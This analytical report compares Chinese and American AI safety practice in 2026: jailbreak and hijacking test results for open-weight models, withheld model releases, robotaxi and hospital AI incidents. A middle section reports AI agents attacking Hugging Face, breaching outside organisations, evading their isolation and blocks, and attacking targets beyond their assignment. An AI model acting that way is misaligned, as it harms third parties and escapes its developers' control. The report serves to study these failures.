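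The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that CAISI showed Chinese models falling further behind, whereas an independent index showed a roughly constant gap. This disagreement is about the models' ability and doesn't affect the safeguard tests, but it is a reason to want a second opinion on anything CAISI measures.

However, CAISI has published several findings that don't help its government's case. It reported that V4 Pro was cheaper to use than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, and that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking well. CAISI also chose its benchmarks for V4 Pro before seeing the results, and repeated some of DeepSeek's and Zhipu's published tests to check that it had set up their models correctly. These precautions and DeepSeek's own jailbreak results make it unlikely that CAISI invented the gap.

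A more serious objection is that CAISI tested the Chinese and American models under different conditions. It downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2 and the other Chinese models and ran them on its own servers, but used the American models through their developers' online services. In the safeguard tests, the American models therefore had extra protection, such as separate software that looks for dangerous requests, while the Chinese models had only the refusals their developers had trained into them.

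That comparison is realistic for someone who downloads a Chinese model and runs it without adding filters. But it may understate the safety of Zhipu's online service, which could have its own filters, and CAISI acknowledges that tests of that service might give different results. China's chatbot standard also calls for companies to use keyword filters, though mostly for political and other banned content.

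The 2025 comparison was a little fairer because it included gpt-oss, an American open-weight model. But NIST's summary doesn't report separate safeguard results for gpt-oss, and those would have been the best comparison with DeepSeek.

The models also differed in age. R1 came out in January 2025 and GPT-5 in August, and developers' safeguards may have improved in those seven months. But age can't explain everything, because Anthropic released Opus 4 in the same month as R1-0528, and the later comparison with Zhipu's GLM-5.2 included Opus 4.6, which was about four months older.

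Finally, a good score offers limited protection if anyone can download the model. CAISI points out that people can remove an open-weight model's refusals altogether, so CAISI's tests measure only how easy the model is to misuse by prompting.

This objection matters much less for hijacking, because the victim is usually the person or company using the agent, who has every reason to leave its protections in place. DeepSeek's customers are therefore at real risk from its models' poor resistance to hijacking, while Zhipu's customers benefit from better resistance.

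### Why might a safeguard be weak?

The most obvious explanation is that the developer made little effort. Zhang Linghan, the scholar who argued for looser rules in 2023, has said that China's rules for frontier AI don't require regular attempts to break a model's safeguards. In an interview highlighted by ChinAI, she said they rely mainly on researchers' ethics and timely reports to the government. A company that wants to release its next model quickly therefore has little legal reason to spend weeks training it to refuse dangerous biology requests.

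Differences between Chinese companies suggest that effort matters. Zhipu had revenue of only $105 million in 2025, far less than OpenAI or Anthropic, but it still produced a model that resisted hijacking better than the other open-weight models in CAISI's tests. So a lack of money alone can't explain why the others did worse. Zhipu's staff have since worked with Concordia AI on *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which suggests that the company is taking more interest in these dangers.

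Lower ability could also explain some failures. An agent has to tell its user's instructions apart from text that only looks like an instruction, and a weaker model may do this less reliably. But lower ability doesn't seem to be the main reason for DeepSeek's results on jailbreaks. In CAISI's later figures, DeepSeek's R1-0528 scored higher than gpt-oss on six of eight capability benchmarks. If gpt-oss was among the American models that complied with only 5 to 12 per cent of harmful requests, R1-0528 was capable enough to refuse far more often than it did.

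Developers may also disagree about what a model should refuse. Security staff build exploits to test their own systems, and biologists ask sensitive questions in ordinary research. Scale AI, an American company, worked with CAISI on 600 similarly ambiguous chemistry questions and put them to about 30 frontier models. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the models usually answered even questions they had identified as potentially dangerous. They were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low. Deciding what to refuse is an unsolved problem outside China too.

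GLM-5.2's cyber results could reflect a deliberate policy of this kind, since it refused most openly malicious requests but helped with exploits when nobody stated a bad purpose. R1-0528's results are harder to explain as a policy, because it answered nearly all of the openly malicious requests once CAISI used a common jailbreak. Zhipu could settle the question for GLM-5.2 by publishing what it trained the model to refuse and how it tested those refusals, but CAISI found that the company had reported no safeguard results.

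## How do developers release and hold back their strongest models?

During 2026 the leading American developers mostly kept their strongest models closed, and several times delayed or restricted a model because of what it could do. Chinese developers more often published their models' weights, which is riskier because nobody can take the weights back. The difference narrowed in the second half of the year, when four large Chinese developers each held something back. American companies disclosed more serious accidents with AI agents than any Chinese company did.

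### What a company gives up when it publishes weights

A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch how people use it, cut off a hacker and repair a weak safeguard. It can do none of this for copies that other people run, and those people can also train the model to stop refusing harmful requests. UK AISI has warned that the growing cyber abilities of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

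In October the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries, according to The Business Times' *China's top AI firms limit cyber capabilities in latest models*. Hackers misuse closed models too, so we can't tell from this how many of the attacks depended on DeepSeek's model being open.

Open weights also help defenders. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face tried to investigate with commercial American models, but they refused to analyse some of the malicious code. It used a Chinese open-weight model instead, according to Hall's *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*. Hanna Foerster, who studies computer science at Cambridge, told Hall that some developers of closed models give special access to researchers working on defence, but that academics who study offensive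 abilities find it much harder to get. These academics can examine an open model without needing permission.

Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, doubts that restricting American developers would keep powerful AI from malicious people, because they could get comparable models elsewhere. His argument is strong for abilities that downloadable models already have, but weaker for new ones. *Import AI 465*, a newsletter by an Anthropic co-founder, reports that UK AISI found recent open models matched the cyber performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier (Clark, 2026). Keeping the best models closed could therefore give software companies a few months to fix flaws before anyone can download a model capable of finding them.

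If a Chinese developer releases the weights of a model that is half a year behind OpenAI's best, it adds less risk than OpenAI would by releasing the weights of that best model. But it still adds some, because hackers can't download OpenAI's closed model.

### Why do Chinese companies publish weights?

Chinese companies have good business reasons to publish weights. American export controls have limited their supply of advanced chips since 2022, so a company such as Moonshot may not have enough computing power to serve everyone who wants its model. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* explains that if Moonshot publishes the weights, other companies can run the model and spread its influence, while Moonshot still sells access itself. Openness also attracts foreign customers. Hall cites a Mozilla report that found that seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter,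 a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese and open-weight in August 2026.

These reasons make it unlikely that Chinese companies publish weights simply because they don't care about the risk, but the weights are no safer as a result. A company that knows the danger and publishes anyway to win customers has a high tolerance for risk, at least when other people bear most of it. Such a company probably loses more business by withholding weights than OpenAI or Anthropic does, because their businesses already depend on keeping their best models closed.

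American companies also publish model weights. In July 2025, OpenAI announced that it would delay its open model indefinitely to run more safety tests, according to TechTarget's *China startup Moonshot AI rivals U.S. with cheap open model*. It later released gpt-oss. Meta became known in AI partly for its open Llama models. In August 2026, it released another open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, and Mark Zuckerberg urged the government to lower barriers to open models, the Hindustan Times reported. In China, Alibaba has not published the weights of its newest flagship model.

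### What four Chinese companies held back

**Zhipu** acted first, launching GLM-5.3 through its own services on 14 August but holding back the weights because the model had become better at finding security flaws than the company had planned. Zhipu said it would use the delay to evaluate the model's safety further and strengthen its safeguards. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the weights appeared two weeks later, on 28 August.

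Zhipu had also worked with Chinese security teams to search real open-source software for flaws. It reported 2,436 flaws in 269 projects, including 1,097 of medium or high severity, according to My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*. Zhipu kept most of the flaws secret while it notified the projects, which was a responsible way to use a dangerous ability. But two weeks isn't long for open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, to repair so many flaws.

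After the delay, Zhipu still published a model that was much better at hacking than its last one. By the company's own figures, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 per cent on a test of building exploits, up from 24.4 per cent for GLM-5.2. According to IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* (2026), the licence requires some large companies that host the model to pass a security review by Zhipu. Criminals would ignore this requirement, though it may influence legitimate businesses.

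**Moonshot** gave up some of its model's hacking ability. While developing Kimi K3.1 Pro, it found cyber material in both the text and the practice tasks it used for training, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*. In October the company said it had removed this material while keeping the model's general coding skills. On Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting flaws, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0 per cent, while a similar version trained without the precautions scored 90.5 per cent.

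This is unusually direct evidence of caution, since Moonshot measured what it had given up. But The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that K3.1 Pro still did better than its predecessor, Kimi K3, whose safeguards had failed to stop it from attempting attacks in the British and American tests. Moonshot also said it aimed not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". That limit is fairly loose. If the frontier includes all models, even closed ones, Moonshot could publish increasingly capable hacking tools as long as the best American models stayed ahead.

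**Tencent** trained its Hy4 model on defensive cybersecurity work, such as finding and fixing flaws, but excluded material on building hacking tools and breaking into systems, according to Sunil and Baptista in *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*. The Standard adds that Tencent filtered out penetration testing, in which security staff attack a system with its owner's permission. This probably makes Hy4 less useful to legitimate customers who do such testing.

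However, Tencent (2026) had already published the weights of a preview version on 28 August, more than two months before it announced these limits. It is unclear whether Tencent trained the preview under the same limits, and if it didn't, it can't recall the published weights. In the model card, *Hy4 Preview*, the developers wrote that they "would rather ship early and hear what breaks". They were discussing ordinary faults, such as spending too long on a problem. Early release is a sensible way to find those, but it would be a bad way to find out whether a model can help hackers.

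**Alibaba** launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November without releasing its weights, as it had done for earlier Qwen flagships (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). Alibaba says it excluded material meant to improve attacks from the model's training and strengthened its safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Kiến Thức's *Alibaba phát hành rộng rãi mô hình AI Qwen4-Max* reports that Alibaba found no sign in internal tests that the model would help users much with dangerous tasks.

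Alibaba may have commercial as well as safety reasons for keeping the model closed. It says Qwen4-Max rivals the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI, so it may hope to charge for access as they do. It is also building far more data centres, which would let it serve more customers itself. But it still plans to publish smaller models from the same series, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*.

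Outsiders have confirmed little of what the four companies say about their models. Nobody has independently verified Moonshot's test scores, and Zhipu and Alibaba also reported their own results. Outside evaluators did test Tencent's Hy4 for its system card. Anyone can check that Alibaba hasn't published its flagship model's weights, but it is much harder to confirm what a company left out of its training data. An evaluator can test for a missing skill, but a model that fails the test may be hiding the skill or need better prompting to use it.

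Filtering data is harder to undo than training a model to refuse, because restoring missing knowledge takes suitable data and more training. Xiaojian Li of Fangcun AI, which helped to assess Hy4, told Bloomberg that filtering was a good balance of cost and effectiveness but "not perfect".

The Chinese government may also have influenced these decisions. In October the Ministry of Commerce proposed banning the export of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. "World-leading" language models could also face limits on their use abroad. Moonshot announced its changes the following week. A company that publishes weights in effect exports them to everyone, so removing a model's offensive abilities might keep it legal to release.

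Two months before the ban was proposed, Zhipu had already delayed releasing its weights, so the draft ban can't be the only reason developers hold models back. The draft also doesn't prove that Beijing mainly fears accidents. Charles Li of TeamT5, which tracks cyber activity in Asia, told Bloomberg that Beijing increasingly sees these abilities as strategic assets.

### What American companies held back

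OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra but still released it quickly. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached "critical" cyber ability, the highest level in its safety policy. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter controls, Reuters reported. On 1 September the company confirmed the rating, its first at that level, and said only a small group of testers would get the full cyber abilities, according to Axios. Two days later OpenAI began giving Astra to selected organisations, with paying ChatGPT users to follow within days. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

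OpenAI withheld Astra's most dangerous abilities but released the product less than four weeks after its warning. It could do this only because Astra is closed. Public safety still depends on the refusals working.

OpenAI made a bigger sacrifice with **GPT-6.1 Astra**. On 28 September Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI was shelving the public release planned for October because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. If the report is accurate, this may be the best example of caution by any developer in 2026, since OpenAI gave up a new product while Anthropic and Google were announcing new models. But OpenAI was also under pressure from Congress and had just had another accident, so releasing the model might have hurt the company in other ways.

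Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, for defensive security work. Like Zhipu's search for flaws, this gives defenders a head start, and it lasts longer because nobody else can download the model. The restriction on Fable 5 came from the Commerce Department, which barred foreign nationals. 9to5Mac reported that Anthropic released an updated version, Fable 5.1, on 1 September.

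Google also restricted initial access to Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced on 30 September, according to Business Today. A limited launch can reflect a shortage of computing power as well as caution. Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. He was implying that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, so he had a reason to mention his company's restraint.

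Both OpenAI and Anthropic also paused some training:

- On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused for two weeks the training that prepares its latest models for release. According to its post *Path to Astra*, it didn't start its largest planned training run until 28 August.
- On 31 August Anthropic said it had stopped external cyber evaluations and suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks.
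- On 25 September OpenAI disclosed a pause on "all training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, in the words quoted by Tom's Hardware's *AI agent fleet likely from Chinese firm Tencent pulled data*. This stopped the models from acting through other software. OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards, the Associated Press reported.

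These pauses delayed the companies in a very competitive market. But they followed accidents, and a company that pauses after its agents attack someone has been less careful than one that properly contains them beforehand. Thorbecke adds that employees at OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly worried that unreleased models are becoming too powerful to launch safely, so some of the pressure for restraint may have come from staff rather than the companies' leaders.

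The US government barred foreign users from Fable 5 as a precaution against misuse by adversaries, and China's draft export ban would serve a similar purpose for Chinese tools. Neither would do much to prevent an accident inside the company that built the model.

### When agents reached outside systems

A model withheld from the public can still be unsafe for its developer to use. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, and Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems during evaluations. The table compares four of the disclosed cases.

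| Developer | When it happened | Scale | Disclosure | Announced response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 11–13 July 2026 | About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face reported the attack on 16 July; OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July | Two-week pause in some training; outside investigations |
| OpenAI | 20 September 2026 | One agent reached an outside chatbot | By 25 September | Stopped the training run; paused tool use by its most capable models |
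| Anthropic | From April 2026 | Models breached three organisations; malicious software ran on 15 systems | 30 July | Stopped external cyber evaluations; paused riskier training |
| Tencent | 28 September to 8 October 2026 | 2,818 recorded attempts to get data from Alibaba's map service, most of them unsuccessful | Researchers on 14 October; Tencent on 16 October | Stronger network controls and monitoring |

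The Hugging Face attack was the largest. METR, which investigated it, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages even though OpenAI had meant to isolate them. Hugging Face made the attack public before OpenAI had established that its agents were probably responsible. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, and METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, published theirs the same day.

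Anthropic took more than three months to tell the public about the first breach, going by the dates Anadolu Agency reported. Either its monitoring was too poor to catch the breach for most of that time, or it noticed and was slow to warn people. It disclosed a fourth hacking incident in September, according to Reuters. The Indian Express' *China's Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour* mentions an Anthropic agent that reported a fake homicide. OpenAI's agents probed US government websites over the summer, the Associated Press reported, but OpenAI didn't disclose this until September.

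Tencent's incident was much less serious. The agents were looking for facts such as which entrances visitors use at parks, museums and zoos. When Alibaba's service blocked them, they tried other ways to get the information. Swarmchasers, the research group that discovered the activity, found no evidence that the agents had breached the service's main protections against automated access. Tencent said the agents were evaluating other companies' models and that the activity didn't come from its own Hunyuan models.

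Tencent responded within two days of the researchers' report and appears to be the first major Chinese company to acknowledge this sort of incident. But it confirmed the activity only after outsiders had published evidence, so its quick reply doesn't show that it would have disclosed the activity unprompted. In the same week, ByteDance announced a new unit for the safety of models and agents.

### Do more incidents mean less caution?

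The American cases include carelessness. OpenAI's agents weren't isolated as the company intended, and Anthropic had set up its evaluations incorrectly. But counting incidents can't show whether Chinese companies are more careful, because the companies may differ in how capable their agents are, how much they test them and how much they disclose.

A more capable model may be more likely to succeed at a break-in, and UK AISI has found that it can also be more likely to attempt one that nobody asked for. In simulations, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web. OpenAI built both models, so a difference between countries can't explain the gap. The public version of Astra should be safer, because UK AISI tested the model without OpenAI's cyber filters.

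Greater ability doesn't excuse the American companies, which knew their agents were powerful and should have contained them accordingly. But if ability is the main explanation, Chinese companies will have more serious incidents as their models catch up, unless they improve their precautions.

Companies that do more testing will have more accidents, even if they are careful. Suppose an American company runs its agents for ten million hours a year and has five incidents, while a Chinese company runs its agents for 100,000 hours and has one. The American company has five times as many incidents, but the Chinese company's rate is 20 times higher. These numbers are invented, and the American company's rate could actually be higher. A fair comparison would require knowing how long each company's agents ran, which tools they could use and whether they had internet access.

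Disclosing accidents also makes a company look worse. If outsiders kept finding incidents that Chinese companies hadn't reported, that would suggest underreporting explains part of the difference. The Tencent case is one such finding, but Hugging Face also reported the July attack before OpenAI did. To judge disclosure, outsiders would need to know when each incident began, when the company noticed it and when it told the public. They would also need to know about failed attempts, because a developer with good controls should have many attempts and few successes.

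An independent evaluator could separate ability from caution by testing Chinese and American agents of similar ability in the same simulated network, first without their developers' safeguards and then with them. The first test would show how readily each model goes beyond its task, and the improvement in the second would show how much the safeguards help. Judging how careful companies are in their own laboratories would still require their internal records. California already requires large developers to report critical safety incidents, and those reports would be much more useful if they included the number of hours the developers' agents ran.

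## What do driverless cars and hospital AI show about deployment?

Cars and hospitals offer a more direct comparison than chatbots because both countries already use AI in both settings, and its mistakes can injure people. In both countries, these systems have often spread quickly, and regulators have imposed limits after something went wrong. Chinese regulators have sometimes acted faster than American ones and restricted a whole industry at once, but they have published much less about the incidents.

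Driver assistance and driverless taxis carry different risks. With driver assistance, known as Level 2, the car steers and brakes while a person watches the road and remains responsible. A Level 3 system drives itself in certain conditions but needs a person ready to take over. Driverless taxis, or robotaxis, are Level 4 systems, which need no driver within a set area.

### Permits and fleets

China's industry ministry, MIIT, must approve a car model before a company can sell it. American carmakers certify their own cars as meeting federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can demand a recall afterwards. No US federal agency has to approve a driver-assistance system before launch.

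Robotaxi companies in China need licences from the cities where they operate, but national ministries can halt licensing nationwide. The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* explains that without new licences a company can't add cars, start a test project or enter another city. In the United States, each state sets its own rules. California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one and public deployment, and a company needs another state agency's approval to charge passengers. Texas had no such permit until a 2025 law created one.

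| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Driver assistance | MIIT approves each model; mandatory standard from January 2027 | Carmakers certify their own cars |
| Robotaxis | City licences under national control; mandatory standard from July 2027 | State permits, which vary widely |
| Crash data | No comparable public database | Companies must report many crashes to NHTSA, which publishes the data |

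China's robotaxi standard is stricter on paper than anything in American federal law. According to Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety*, a Level 3 or Level 4 system must drive at least as safely as a competent and attentive person. Manufacturers must test it in simulation, on closed tracks and on public roads, and approval includes a review of their safety case, the documented argument that the system is safe enough. An earlier version from 2024 was only a recommendation. TechNode's *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public* (2026) reported the release of the final text on 1 September. Xiaomi and a Baidu subsidiary helped draft it, as DeepSeek and Alibaba did with the chatbot standard.

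Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, is the largest American operator. It has roughly 4,000 cars and reportedly wants 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). It served 13 metropolitan areas at the start of September (Herger, 2026, *4 Million Trips Per Month?*) and 15 cities by mid-November (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo says it provides more than half a million trips a week.

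Baidu's Apollo Go is China's largest driverless-car operator. Baidu (2026) reported 3.2 million driverless rides in the first quarter of the year, or about 250,000 a week. By August the service had reached 28 cities worldwide. Sing Tao Headline reported in April that Apollo Go had about 400 driverless cars in Wuhan, its largest market. Tesla's service is newer, and a reliable count of its driverless cars is hard to find. NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab one day after its launch in Austin, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

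### The Xiaomi crash

On 29 March 2025 a Xiaomi SU7, an electric saloon, crashed on an expressway in Anhui province and caught fire, killing three students. Xiaomi said the car was using driver assistance at 116 km/h as it approached a stretch closed for roadworks. The system gave a warning and the driver took over. Zhang (2025) reports that the car hit a cement pole seconds later, at 97 km/h, and that officials had not blamed Xiaomi by mid-April.

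A person was steering at the moment of impact, but the software had left them only seconds to react. This is a basic weakness of driver assistance. The better it works on ordinary roads, the less attention drivers pay, yet they have to take over in the situations it can't handle.

Less than three weeks after the crash, MIIT met almost 60 representatives of the car industry and set out limits. Carmakers could no longer advertise driver assistance as "autonomous driving" or "intelligent driving", CleanTechnica (2025) reports. They also had to stop testing unfinished software on the public and validate each update before sending it to customers' cars. newmobility.news' *China drastically tightens screws on autonomous driving* (2025) adds that MIIT banned features that let a car park itself or drive to its owner with nobody inside. These limits were a real setback for carmakers, who had been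 competing to add new features every month.

MIIT had begun to tighten its rules before the crash. On 25 February, it and the market regulator issued a notice on approvals, recalls and software updates, according to CMS's *MIIT and SAMR Further Strengthening the Administration of Automobile Product Admission*. So the crash probably sped up and toughened a policy already under way.

Fortune's *Xiaomi EV sales fall after deadly crash, false advertising claims* (2025) reports that SU7 orders fell 55 per cent from March to April, after the crash, though buyers were also angry about the marketing of another version of the car.

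The April limits didn't end the problem. In October 2025, a Changan car using driver assistance hit a broken-down trailer on an expressway in Jiangxi province, killing a family of three. The driver's hands had been off the wheel for about 13 seconds. The official investigation mainly blamed distraction and over-reliance on the system, according to City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability*. That seems lenient toward the carmaker, since the car also failed to detect the trailer in its lane.

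In July 2026 the government issued a mandatory standard for driver assistance. It covers what the systems must be able to do, how they record data and how carmakers train users. By then 70 per cent of new passenger cars in China had driver assistance, according to Xinhua's *China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026). The standard takes effect on 1 January 2027, 21 months after the Xiaomi crash. Cui Dongshu of the China Passenger Car Association told City News Service that any update affecting automated control will need safety validation, including road tests.

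The crash also led regulators to begin drafting requirements for door handles, which are unrelated to AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Xiaomi Driver Death Fuels China Push For New EV Door Design* (2025). In a separate SU7 fire that October, bystanders couldn't open the doors. 吳's *小米SU7司機燒死報告出爐* reports that from January 2027, cars sold in China must have outside handles with a mechanical release.

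American regulators have been slower than China's to police how companies describe driver assistance. California's DMV accused Tesla in 2022 of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving". A judge agreed in December 2025, but the decision applied only to Tesla in California. Tesla was able to defend itself at a hearing, whereas MIIT announced its limits at a meeting.

### Robotaxis that stopped and robotaxis that didn't

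On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 Apollo Go cars stopped on the streets of Wuhan. One passenger said that the system kept cutting off his emergency calls and that he rang customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered, Ifeng reports. Police said that nobody was hurt and that a system fault was the likely cause.

MIIT and two other agencies responded by calling in officials from the cities with robotaxis and telling them to carry out safety reviews. The government also stopped issuing new licences, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg anonymously. This also kept Baidu's competitors, such as Pony AI and WeRide, from expanding, though their cars hadn't stopped. Waymo's cars had shut down during a power cut in San Francisco the previous December, an outage that Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026) calls "similar, albeit less dramatic".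 The US government has no national licensing system it could have frozen in response.

The freeze lasted about three months. The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026) reports that the review finished in late June and that some cities were issuing permits again by July. The freeze is good evidence that Beijing will sometimes delay an industry it badly wants to succeed. But Beijing also freezes licences for reasons other than safety, as it did in late 2024 after Wuhan residents protested that robotaxis would take taxi drivers' jobs.

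A city transport official had promised in April to publish the findings, but the public still didn't know what had gone wrong when Apollo Go returned to three Wuhan districts in August. By early September, Baidu had not disclosed the cause or the repairs, according to FintecDaily, a Chinese financial news site. Other robotaxi companies might have the same fault and, without these details, have little chance to learn from Baidu's experience.

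Waymo's cars had the opposite problem and kept moving when they should have stopped. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. On 18 May 2026, seven of its cars drove between the cones into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). Waymo suspended freeway rides and recalled 3,871 vehicles to correct their software. In CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, one passenger said his car sped up as it entered a construction zone and he thought he was going to die.

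Waymo resumed freeway rides in late July. On 5 November, three of its cars drove into a construction closure on US 101, and the next day another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic. California's DMV banned driverless Waymos from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". It said cars had kept entering construction zones despite an earlier restriction and corrective work after incidents in May. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets, which the California order didn't require (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*).

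The ban has no end date. Before the DMV lifts it, Waymo must show that its cars can recognise construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo's cars can still drive on ordinary streets, and the company can test them on freeways with a specialist behind the wheel. The ban is narrower than China's freeze, and the public knows why the DMV imposed it.

Waymo hasn't been very cautious on freeways. It resumed rides about ten weeks after the May incidents with a repair that didn't work well enough. It had also recalled about 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 because they were passing stopped school buses. Passengers in Wuhan can't tell whether Baidu repaired its system properly.

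### Whose robotaxis crash more often?

As with incidents involving AI agents, a fair comparison needs a rate:

crash rate = number of crashes ÷ distance driven

Accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled last year as the company put more of them on the road, but the Los Angeles Times found in federal data that the company's crash rate per mile is falling.

The main public safety figure for Apollo Go comes from its operator, Baidu, which says its driverless cars averaged about one airbag deployment every 14.4 million kilometres up to the end of June. At that rate, there would have been about 17 deployments over the 240 million driverless kilometres Baidu had reported by August. Human drivers in most countries have serious crashes much more often, but they drive on all sorts of roads, many of them faster than those robotaxis use.

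The figure leaves out most of the information needed for a comparison with Waymo. In its announcement, Baidu doesn't say how many crashes happened without any airbag opening, whether it counts crashes in which only the other car's airbag opened, or how much of the driving was on quiet suburban roads. The Chinese government publishes no crash-by-crash data that outsiders could use to check the company's total. Without this information, nobody can fairly rank the two countries' robotaxis.

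Crash rates for driver assistance are even harder to work out. American companies have to report only the more serious crashes to NHTSA, and they don't have to report how far customers drive with the system switched on. In China, the public has neither crash counts nor distances.

Crash rates would also leave out the failures that worried regulators most in 2026. Police reported no injuries in Wuhan, and Waymo says the recent construction zone incidents on US 101 involved no collisions. A hundred cars blocking a city's roads could delay ambulances, and a car driving fast past road workers could kill one of them, but neither event would raise the company's count of airbag deployments.

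### DeepSeek in Chinese hospitals

DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model in January 2025, so hospitals could run it cheaply on their own computers without sending patients' records to another company. Within a few months, more than 300 Chinese hospitals had begun using DeepSeek's models, according to *DeepSeek's "Low-Cost" Adoption Across China's Hospital Systems* (Zeng, Qin and colleagues, 2025), published in the American medical journal *JAMA*. Some hospitals used them to support diagnosis and treatment decisions.

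The article was subtitled "Too Fast, Too Soon?" Its writers were mostly based in China and included Tien Yin Wong, a Singaporean eye specialist at Tsinghua University. They warned that the models can give plausible but wrong answers, and that doctors might rely on them too heavily. They also worried that hospitals running their own systems would have to protect them from hackers, which many are poorly equipped to do.

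The number of hospitals shows how popular the models were, but not how many patients they affected. A hospital that uses DeepSeek to summarise meetings counts the same as one that uses it to suggest diagnoses. There is also no public count of patients the models helped or harmed.

China had limited AI's role in medicine before DeepSeek arrived. National rules on online healthcare, issued in 2022, bar AI from replacing doctors in diagnosis and treatment and forbid software from generating prescriptions automatically. Hunan province repeated the ban on automatic prescriptions in February 2025, as enthusiasm for DeepSeek was spreading. Software sold for diagnosis also needs approval as a medical device, and the national regulator must approve higher-risk products.

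Hospitals can avoid that approval by using a general-purpose model. If a hospital installs DeepSeek as an "assistant" and a doctor signs the final decision, the hospital can say it isn't using a diagnostic device. The main safeguard is then the doctor's signature, which is a weak one if the doctor sees 80 patients a day and the model is usually right. In November 2025, China's government set a goal of bringing AI assistance to nearly all primary care by 2030.

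The United States has a similar gap. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled medical devices by mid-2025, most of them for reading scans and other images. For most devices, the manufacturer showed that the product was substantially equivalent to an existing one, which often doesn't require a new clinical trial. A 2016 law exempts some software that advises doctors, if they can check the reasons for its advice. The FDA interpreted this exemption narrowly in 2022, then more broadly in January 2026. Software that only writes up a doctor's notes also usually falls outside FDA review.

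American hospitals have also adopted AI before anyone outside the manufacturer had tested it well. Hundreds used a tool from Epic, a large supplier of medical records software, meant to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The FDA had not reviewed it. Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested it on 38,455 hospital stays in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021). The tool missed two thirds of the patients who developed sepsis and raised so many alerts that staff were likely to start ignoring them. Epic later revised it.

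China's rules on prescribing are more cautious than those in the United States. In January 2026, Utah began a pilot that lets an AI system from Doctronic renew some routine prescriptions. Doctors check an initial batch for each type of drug, and the system can then renew prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. China's ban on automatic prescriptions would rule this out. The ban doesn't make every Chinese patient safer, because renewing a familiar blood-pressure drug may well be less risky than asking an unreviewed chatbot for help with a difficult diagnosis.

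### Is it a Chinese habit to restrict AI only after an accident?

The order of events in the Xiaomi case fits the view that China takes risks first and makes rules later. Most new cars there already had driver assistance by the time the government issued a binding standard. But Tesla sold similar systems to Americans for years without federal approval, and Epic's sepsis tool reached hundreds of hospitals before outsiders showed how poorly it worked. Robotaxis fit the pattern less well, since Baidu and Waymo both needed permits to carry passengers in Wuhan and San Francisco. The permits didn't prevent the failures, which appeared only once the companies had large fleets or moved onto faster roads.

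The two governments differ more in what they do after something goes wrong. After the Xiaomi crash and the Wuhan outage, Chinese ministries restricted every company in the industry within weeks, including those not involved. California restricted one company, and banned its driverless cars from freeways only after an earlier restriction failed to prevent a second round of incidents. The Chinese government therefore accepted more delay and lost business in these cases.

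The Chinese government was much less willing to explain itself. The unpublished cause of the Wuhan outage is a small example of the secrecy that worried Drexel and Kelley. Their broader claim is that China tolerates more danger than the United States in order to catch up. The response to the outage gives that claim little support, because the government stopped its robotaxi companies from expanding for three months even though nobody was hurt.

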